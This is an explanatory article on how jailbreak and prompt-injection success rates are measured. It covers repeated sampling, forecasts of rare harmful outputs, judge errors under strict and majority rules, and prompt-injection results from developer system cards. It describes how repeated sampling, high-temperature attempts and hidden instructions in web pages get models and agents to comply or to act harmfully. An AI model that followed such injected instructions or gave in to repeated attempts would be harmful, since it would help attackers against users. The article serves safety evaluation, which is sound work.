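A rising exponent at small k is compatible with SABER, because a Beta distribution gives an exact power law only when k is large. In the earlier graded model, for example, the unbroken share is 9/(9 + k), and its exponent rises from 0.18 at two attempts to 0.92 at 100, then approaches 1. Biroli's exponent kept rising, which is stronger evidence against SABER. Biroli proposes a log-normal distribution of success chances, in which the logarithm of the chance follows a bell curve. It has fewer extremely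 hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster.

Biroli fitted both distributions to results from at most 100 altered prompts per request and compared their predictions with the results for up to 10,000 prompts. For the share of requests still unbroken, the predictions from Biroli's distribution were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta predictions were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

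These results are consistent with SABER's small error in percentage points. If the true unbroken share is 1%, a prediction of 1.9% is almost twice the true value but less than one percentage point off. SABER can therefore be accurate enough for a developer to learn that a persistent attacker will break about 90% of requests, but still be a poor guide to how many requests will survive 10,000 attempts.

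Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential drop. Biroli attributes the drop to the limited number of requests in a test. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, the curve depends only on that request, as in the invented example after 1,000 attempts. In Biroli's data, the drop came later when the test included more requests. A strict refusal rate over thousands of responses has the same weakness, since it may depend on a handful of prompts.

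This effect could also account for part of the rise in the exponent that Biroli reported with the main judge, because the hardest request began to dominate the smaller model's curve at about 100 attempts. The exponent also rose with a stricter judge, which is better evidence because the effect would begin only beyond 10,000 attempts under that judge's labels. Most of the experiments altered the model's numerical representation of the prompt rather than the text itself, and all the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

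*Depth, Not Breadth* found another departure from the Beta distribution. In its tests, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100 attempts. The researchers had to add a separate group of requests with a success chance of exactly zero. If such a group exists, ASR@k levels off below 100%. But 100 failures are not enough to distinguish a request that can never succeed from one with a 0.1% chance per attempt, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts depends heavily on which of these the forecaster assumes.

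### How sampling changes the size and order of success rates

Feng and colleagues found that, with one attempt, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate against GPT-4.1-mini than one called Augmentation. By 15 attempts, Augmentation had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts Augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

Such a reversal can occur simply because two attacks' successes are spread differently across requests. Suppose one attack always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 5% of the time on every request. Their ASR@1 values are 20% and 5%, but the second attack overtakes the first at the fifth attempt and has succeeded on 54% of requests by the fifteenth. ASR@1 is a mean over attempts, so a developer who ranked attacks by it would prioritize the first, even if the likely attacker could try 15 times.

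*Fair ASR* (2026) found that the ranking of some attacks reversed as the number of calls to the target model increased. It gave eight attacks the same number of calls to each target, from 1 to 100, and averaged their success rates over five targets. An attack called TAP ranked second with one, five and ten calls, but Best-of-N tied with it at 59.6% with 30 calls and was ahead of it with 50 and 100.

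The ranking of models can also change. Beyer and colleagues tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests. The table compares the success rates of one attack when they drew one response and when they drew 50 after preparing the attack prompt.

| Model | 1 response | 50 responses | Increase (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 2% | 11% | 9 |
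| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% | 48 |

Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response but less safe with 50. The deeper safety training on Llama 2 7B also looked almost as effective as the added defence on Llama 3 8B until the researchers drew more responses.

Much of the increase in the table comes from giving the attacker more chances. Beyer and colleagues therefore compared attacks using the same total computation, shifting some of it from improving the prompt to sampling responses. Sampling more responses still raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points over the usual single response. For the attack they studied most closely, further work on the prompt mainly reduced refusals and did little to make the remaining responses more harmful, so the refusal rate captured most of the attack's effect.

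### From repeated attempts to a whole deployment

A deployed model may receive millions of different queries once each. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that scale from a small test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is ASR@k with a different query at each attempt.

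Small probabilities can add up to a large risk. Suppose each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response. A test with ten samples per query would have an expected pass rate of 99.99% under the strict rule and almost exactly 100% under majority vote. If users sent each query once, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 63%.

The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk, and a small test may miss them. Jones and colleagues use the ten highest probabilities in a test to estimate how high the top probabilities would be in a larger set. They convert each probability, p, to a score of −log(−log p), plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, and fit a straight line, which they extend to rarer queries. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points range from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1%,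 and the line can be extended to the worst 0.001%, or about one query in a set of 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were that close. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

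A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Most of these tests also measured only the probability of one specific harmful text, which is narrower than harmful compliance but takes much less work than sampling and judging many responses. The researchers ran a smaller test with sampled responses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that test, forecasts of when the worst query's probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time.

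The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. The line is fitted to ten values, so a different sample of test queries can change the forecast considerably.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. A success rate estimates an underlying quantity, such as the chance that one response is harmful or the chance that at least one of 50 is. If two studies estimate different quantities, more data will not make their results comparable. The paper gives the analogy of comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

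Its main example is a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. The new attack drew 392 responses per prompt, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and succeeded if the response a scoring model rated highest was harmful. The established attack drew one response per prompt. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The figures therefore do not show that the new attack was better.

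Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 responses per prompt at each setting from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The average success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 increased with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt whose chance rises from zero to 2% barely affects the average, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 responses. This result supports the same explanation for why Larsen and Broadwater appear to disagree about temperature.

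Repeated sampling can also be about as effective as elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier evaluation of 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts each, reported 88% for the best attack on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. It reported 31% for unaltered prompts, but sampled only one response per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

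Besides the same counting rule, a valid comparison requires harmful prompts and a judge that labels the responses accurately. Some of the 160 prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model that answers such prompts gets a lower strict refusal rate without being more dangerous.

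Testers also have to decide what counts as an equal number of chances. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the Vicuna model, DeepInception and one that rewrites prompts. Under the original procedures, the rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel runs to one, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. They caution that the number of responses was not the only cause of the reversal, because fewer runs also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points.

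Two attacks that sample the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation, since some attacks need extra computation to prepare each prompt. In the study by Beyer and colleagues, one step of improving a prompt took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more response. A limit on responses suits tests that model a service that blocks users after a certain number of requests, while a limit on computation suits tests that model an attacker who runs an open model privately. Two attacks could rank differently under these limits.

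## How judge errors change the strict and majority rates

Under the strict rule, a prompt fails if the judge mislabels even one refusal as compliance, which becomes more likely as testers draw more samples. This is the main objection to the strict rule, because a low strict rate may reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior. Under the majority rule, most of these errors don't change the result, but neither do most real lapses.

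### How false alarms add up

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request every time, and the judge wrongly labels 1% of those refusals as compliance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all m labels for a request are correct is 0.99^m. The strict refusal rate should be 100%, but the measured rate would be 90.4% with ten samples per request and 36.6% with a hundred. The majority rate barely changes, because at least five of a request's ten labels would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority of refusals.

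| Refusals the judge mislabels | Mean | Majority, 10 samples | Strict, 10 samples | Strict, 100 samples |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | >99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 99.0% | >99.9% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 95.0% | >99.9% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 99.8% | 34.9% | <0.01% |

A perfect judge would report the same rates for a model that really complied 1% of the time. The tester can't tell judge errors from real compliance by the counts alone, and has to check the judge's labels against the responses.

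As models refuse more reliably, judge errors make up a larger share of apparent non-refusals. If a model complies 1% of the time and the judge mislabels 1% of refusals as compliance, about half of the apparent non-refusals are judge errors. If the model complies only 0.1% of the time, the errors outnumber the real non-refusals by ten to one.

The table assumes that errors fall on responses at random. A judge might instead misread every refusal to certain prompts, for example because the model repeats the dangerous request while declining it. If that happened on 1% of prompts, all three rates would be 99% for any number of samples. The majority rule would not correct these errors, because most of the labels on those prompts would be wrong.

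### Missed non-refusals raise every rate

Judges also make the opposite mistake, labeling a non-refusal as a refusal. The next table shows the effect of a judge that misses half of all non-refusals, with ten samples per prompt and the same refusal probability on every prompt. Each cell gives the true rate followed by the measured rate.

| True chance of refusal | Mean | Majority | Strict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
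| 0.5 | 50% → 75% | 37.7% → 92.2% | 0.1% → 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% → 95% | 99.8% → >99.9% | 34.9% → 59.9% |

The majority rate rises most for the model that refuses half the time, and the strict rate rises most for the model that usually refuses. If the judge misses enough non-refusals, the strict rate can make a model look much safer than it is, so it isn't always a cautious estimate.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how easily judges that look for harmful content make such misses. Changing only the style of the responses raised a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges passed every harmful response as safe when the responses were written to deceive them.

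### How far judges agree with each other and with people

In part of Larsen's study of repeated requests, two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified the same 35,005 responses from two of the tested models as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Because most of the responses were refusals, two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

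Of the responses that Llama labelled as refusals, Claude labelled 2,520 as partial or full answers. The reverse happened for only 203 responses. If partial answers are counted as non-refusals, the mean refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama as the judge and 80.4% with Claude. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

The disagreements were also concentrated on certain prompts. Claude rejected 8.3% of Llama's refusal labels. If these disagreements had been spread randomly, the strict rate over 20 responses would have been at most about 18% under Claude's labels. The published figures imply that it was above 50% for both models. Judge errors may therefore lower real strict rates by less than they would if they were independent.

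Larsen also found that Claude gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and to 3.61% of pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen at temperature zero, the label changed on 81 prompts, and the judge alone caused at least nine of those changes. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with a label change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Much of the inconsistency therefore remains when the judges agree. The drop doesn't measure judge error, because judges are also most likely to disagree when the model's response really is borderline.

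Comparisons with human labels are less reassuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, a category that covered direct and indirect refusals, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. The paper reverses the two percentages, giving harmful responses the larger share, but the counts fit its statement that the lowest harm scores were the most common.

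Four widely used judges did only slightly better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that judges classify easily, so the result does not show that the judges do this poorly on ordinary responses. It still matters for the strict rule, because flagged responses are the ones that make a prompt fail.

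False alarms also remain a problem in newer tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported that their judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Three of the eight models they tested appeared to produce fewer unsafe responses with an attack than without one, and the researchers list judge behaviour among the possible reasons.

### When errors differ between models

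Judge errors can change how models rank when a judge errs differently on different models, whereas the same errors on every model would leave most rankings intact. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm but rarely made this mistake on other models.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automatic judge gave o1 a safety score of about 87.5% and Claude about 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the scores at 92% and 90%, too close to show that either model was safer. The judge had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than five.

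The same researchers ran two common judges on 5.27 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the attack success rates the two judges gave varied by up to 24 percentage points across models and 25 across attacks. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, but when the two judges disagree on a response, at least one must also disagree with people.

Judging is the last of several sources of noise in a safety test. Beyer and colleagues describe earlier ones, including the small number of prompts. A model that fails on 75 of 150 prompts could have a true failure rate from about 42% to 58%. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on between 71% and 85% of prompts, depending on technical details such as the formatting around the user's message and the numerical precision used to run the model. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede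 the conversation, lowered the figure to 47%. A difference of a few points between two strict rates may therefore come from the sample of prompts or the technical setup rather than from a difference in refusals.

### One set of requests, four success rates

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the choice of judge can matter after many samples. Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times, and the researchers applied two other automatic checks to the responses, in addition to the phrase check and manual review mentioned earlier. The last column is equivalent to a strict rate.

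| Check | Success within 100 responses | No success |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of a list of refusal phrases | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 50% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% | about 58% |

With one response per request, the three automatic checks gave the same result because none of them recorded a success. Their results differed only with repeated sampling. A phrase check that wrongly counts 5% of responses as successes would be expected to record at least one false success on 99.4% of requests within 100 tries.

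Some of the spread comes from different definitions rather than mistakes. The phrase check counts non-refusals, while the Qwen3 evaluator counts specific and convincing answers. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, which is neither a refusal nor useful help. The classifier's figure also depends on another program that chose which response the classifier scored. The manual review relied on one researcher's judgement, so its figure of 42% is a rough estimate. However, the review largely agreed with the Qwen3 evaluator on the requests the evaluator counted as successes.

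The phrase check failed more obviously on requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It counted 96.0% of cases across three models as successes, while the Qwen3 evaluator reported 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses the researchers examined, the model had only translated the request back into English.

### When "strict" favours the model

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied a unanimity rule to attacks instead of refusals. They had a judge assess responses to successful attack prompts up to ten times each, and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges.

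Going from one verdict to ten lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For an attack called PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature zero, one verdict gave the same success rate as ten. The drop therefore came from the judge changing its verdict on the same response, not from any change in the model.

The all-must-agree attack rule makes the model look safer, whereas the strict refusal rule makes it look less safe. Suppose nine of a prompt's ten labels are "refusal" and one is "harmful". The strict refusal rule counts the prompt as a failure of the model, while the all-must-agree attack rule counts it as a failure of the attack. Because "strict" could describe either rule, a report has to state which label must be unanimous.

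Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but their results don't establish this, because requiring unanimous verdicts also removes real successes. If every response were harmful and the judge labelled each one harmful 98% of the time, the measured success rate would fall from 98% with one verdict to 82% when all ten verdicts had to agree, a drop similar to PAIR's. Human labels would be needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

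The number of prompts is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. Ten seems more likely, since the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. With ten prompts and five runs of each attack, a success rate would be based on 50 results, and all the rates in the paper correspond to whole numbers out of 50. A drop of 12 points would then be a change in six results. The direction of the effect is convincing because it appeared in every combination, but its size is not precise.

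### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to run the judge at temperature zero, which removes most contradictions on identical texts, though hosted models can still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each at temperature zero and found exact matches 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those were free-form answers, which can differ in far more ways than a one-word label.

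A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that models gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. In a refusal test, errors can also accumulate even when the judge runs at temperature zero, because the m responses to a prompt are usually different texts and the judge can misclassify any of them.

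Testers can instead take a majority vote of several verdicts on each response. If errors are random and occur 1% of the time, a vote of three cuts the error rate to about 0.03%. With 100 samples, this raises the strict rate for a model that always refuses from 36.6% to 97.1%. A vote of three also triples the cost of judging, and it helps only with random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two good answers. On average, it took 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% probability of matching the result of 50. Choosing between good answers is harder than recognising a refusal, so a refusal test may need fewer verdicts.

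Re-judging only the responses flagged as non-refusals takes much less work than re-judging every response. If a model refuses all ten times on each of 100 prompts, a judge with a 1% error rate wrongly flags about ten of the 1,000 responses. A second judge with the same error rate, making independent mistakes, would wrongly confirm about one in a hundred of those flags. The strict rate would rise to 99.9%, or to 99.0% with 100 samples per prompt.

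However, real judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Re-judging apparent non-refusals can remove false alarms, but if the second judge wrongly overturns real non-refusals, the strict rate becomes too high. Re-judging also can't find non-refusals that the original judge missed, so a tester should also check a random sample of the apparent refusals.

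Human review of the flagged responses avoids some of these shared errors. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, supports focusing review on those responses. It checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures by hand, and every error it found was a failed attack that the judge had counted as successful. It cautions that the judge may still have missed successful attacks outside the sample.

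The strict rule reduces the number of responses that people need to check. In Larsen's study, the judge labelled about 12,000 of the 70,080 responses as partial or full answers. A reviewer would have to check all of these to get an accurate mean. Under the strict rule, one confirmed non-refusal fails a prompt, so the reviewer could then skip the rest of that prompt's responses. Reviewers still have to read harmful material, and they also make mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues rechecked 90 labels from hired reviewers and agreed with 95% of them.

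Another way to reduce the effect of judge errors is to require more than one non-refusal before counting a prompt as failed. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. With a 1% judge error rate and ten samples per prompt, a model that always refuses would score 99.6% if the rule allowed one non-refusal. But a model that really complied 1% of the time would get the same score with a perfect judge, so the looser rule also hides the rare compliance that the strict rule is meant to detect.

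Testers can also correct for a known error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that applies to the mean:

corrected rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

q₁ is the share of true refusals that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ is the share of true non-refusals that it labels correctly. If the measured rate is 97%, with q₁ = 0.99 and q₀ = 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.87/0.89, or 97.8%.

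The strict rate needs a different correction because it depends on whole sets of responses. If errors are independent and the judge misses few non-refusals, dividing the measured strict rate by q₁^m gives an approximate answer. With a q₁ of 0.99, the divisor is 0.904 for ten samples and 0.366 for 100. At 100 samples, a small mistake in q₁ greatly changes the result. A measured strict rate of 30% would be corrected to 82% with a q₁ of 0.99, but to an impossible 136% with a q₁ of 0.985.

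Estimating q₁ that precisely takes many human labels. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a badly flawed judge, but even if the judge labels 100 refusals correctly, its error rate could still be almost 3% by the rule of three. At that rate, a model that always refused would have a strict rate of only about 74% with ten samples.

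Testers may also need separate labels for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested corrections on judges that graded exam answers from two models. In one subject, applying the same error rates to both models made the better model appear clearly worse. The correction also becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. Fiedler advises treating all estimates from such a judge with more caution instead of relying on another formula to correct them.

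## What developers and agent benchmarks report

Anthropic publishes an average rate for plain harmful requests, and for many attacks on agents it also publishes how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. Both figures appear in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model and their results. Two agent benchmarks from October 2026 count a task as safe only if every attempt at it is safe.

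### Plain harmful requests

Anthropic's main test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. A response counts as harmless if it does not help with the harm, so safe partial answers count as well as refusals. Without a system prompt, 96.34% of Opus 5's responses were harmless, compared with 98.54% with the Claude app's system prompt. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 97.46% and 98.79%.

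The card does not state how many responses Anthropic sampled per prompt, and refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for most of the method. The margin of error on the 96.34% figure is 0.16 points. Assuming independent responses, a margin that small would require about 14,000 responses if it is one standard error, or 53,000 if it is a 95% interval. The average is precise, but it doesn't show how the harmful responses were spread across prompts. With ten independent samples per prompt, the expected share of prompts with only harmless responses could be anywhere from 68.9% to 96.3% for Opus 5, and from 77.3% to 97.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 could therefore have the better strict rate even though Opus 4.8 has the better average.

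Results from some of the smaller tests give clues to how many responses were sampled per prompt. Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the time on Anthropic's set of 300 harmless election prompts. One refusal in 300 responses would be 0.33%, and one in 600 is 0.17%, so Anthropic probably sampled two responses per prompt. It combines results with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), which suggests one response under each setting.

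A test of 112 malicious computer tasks fits the same pattern. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. These rates match 210 and 183 refusals out of 224. Anthropic could not have calculated a ten-sample strict rate from one run per setting.

Anthropic could have done so for Claude Code, its programming agent. It ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each, and Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time. That is about 67 non-refusals in 610 responses, which could have been spread over anywhere from seven prompts to all 61. The strict refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 88.5%, and the majority rate anywhere from 78.7% to 100%. If the model had the same 89% chance of refusing every prompt, the expected strict rate would be 31%.

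Anthropic also repeats some longer tests but varies them each time. For elections, it ran 12 scenarios ten times each, with different simulated users and conversation lengths. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 91% of the 120 conversations. A conversation fails if it contains one bad reply, so the scoring is strict within each conversation, but the published rate is an average across conversations.

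For online influence campaigns, Anthropic reports the median score from eight runs by a version of the model with reduced safety training. Opus 5's medians on the two scenarios were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. Like a majority vote, the median is little affected by one unusually good or bad run. The best of the eight runs would better indicate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### What an attempt means in attacks on agents

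Anthropic gives more detail about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page. The tests differ in how they count attempts.

Gray Swan, a security company, built one test of 28 scenarios with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants wrote attacks against leading models, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked on several of them. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Each attempt is therefore probably a different attack rather than a repeat of the same text, although the card doesn't explain how Anthropic drew the attempts from the collection.

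For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario and learns from earlier results. In the coding test, Gray Swan prepared the attacker on older models and then used it against the newer ones. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly against the test cases. Anthropic's browser test uses attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

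Anthropic calls its tests with adaptive attackers deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and each failed attempt raises the risk of detection. Both are reasons not to treat a 200-attempt figure as the risk to an ordinary user. But Anthropic also points out that a single hidden instruction on a public page can reach any agent that reads the page, as in Halloran's recipe example.

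### How the gap changed between model generations

On the Gray Swan test, Opus 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 both with one attempt and with fifteen. The last column of the table shows what the fifteen-attempt rate would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Difference (points) | Ratio | 15 attempts with equal chances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
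| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 16.9 | 6.5 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 5.0 | 11 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 10 | 3.0% |

The difference in points is much smaller for the safer models, but the ratio is larger for both Claude models than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the ratio approaches the number of attempts as failures become rare. The ratios of 10 and 11 are too close to rank. Anthropic rounds the rates to one decimal place, so the true ratio for Opus 5 could be anywhere from about 8 to 14.

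For all three models, the actual rate at fifteen attempts is well below the equal-chance rate. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if the one-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, equal chances would give 2.2%. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to break than others.

Not every new generation improved as much. At fifteen attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had higher rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. The most robust model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have made the other companies' models look more robust.

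The computer-use figures cover three generations of Opus. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's February 2026 system card, and the others come from the Opus 5 card. All the models were tested with thinking turned on and no extra safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 60.8 | 4.4 |
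| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% | 42.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 6.6 | 13 |

Here the gap closed and the ratio rose with each generation. However, the test has only 14 scenarios, and all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 came from one of them. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, the attacker would have been expected to break about nine of the 14. One broken scenario out of 14 is also weak evidence about new scenarios, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with an attacker being able to break up to 30% of similar ones.

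Anthropic may have changed the attacker between the two cards, so the Opus 4.6 row may be only roughly comparable. According to VentureBeat, no coding attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts. In the later card, 7.03% of coding attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios. A stronger attack is a more likely explanation for the difference than a large decline in safety, especially since Opus 4.8 did better on computer use.

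An older Gray Swan test shows the same clustering over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every target had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38.2% with ten attempts and 99.2% with 100. That estimate is only slightly too high at ten attempts but far too high at 100, when more than a third of targets remained unbroken.

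These results do not belong in the same series as the newer ones. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, and the replacement uses different scenarios and attacks. The fall from 33.6% at ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% at fifteen attempts for Opus 5 therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test.

### Three rules applied to browser attacks

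Anthropic publishes enough detail about its browser test to put limits on all three rates for recent models. The test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and software checks whether each attack worked, so errors by a language-model judge can't accumulate. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which the table converts into resistance rates. A scenario passes the strict rule if all ten attempts fail and the majority rule if at least six do.

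| Model, with thinking | Mean | Majority | Strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% | 37.2% to 89.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 93.0% to 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.1% | 100% | 93.0% |

Sonnet 5 would have a perfect score under majority vote, although the attackers broke nine of its scenarios. Only 12 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, and each broken scenario accounts for at least one of them. Even if the other three successes all came from the same scenario, it would have had four in ten attempts, one fewer than the five needed to fail the majority rule.

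The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is also much larger in the mean than in the strict rate. Attacks succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 (about 48 successes to 12) but broke only two more scenarios. Opus 5 failed repeatedly on a few scenarios, while Sonnet 5 failed just once on most of the scenarios that broke it. An attacker with one attempt at a random scenario would therefore do much better against Opus 5, but an attacker with ten attempts would find little difference between the models.

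Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with auto mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the result depends on auto mode. The result is strong evidence of improvement, but by the rule of three, zero broken scenarios out of 129 is still compatible with attackers breaking up to about 2.3% of similar ones.

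Safeguards can also move the mean and the strict rate in different directions. In the coding test, software that scans incoming material lowered the share of successful attempts on Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The rates correspond to about 36 successes in 8,000 attempts without the software and 33 with it, so a few successes in new scenarios were enough to raise the scenario count.

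### A benchmark that requires five safe attempts

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to ordinary office requests. The agent can do harm through carelessness in these tasks, even though nobody asks it to. In one example, a manager asks the agent to schedule a meeting about an employee's poor performance. The agent should book the meeting without revealing the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read.

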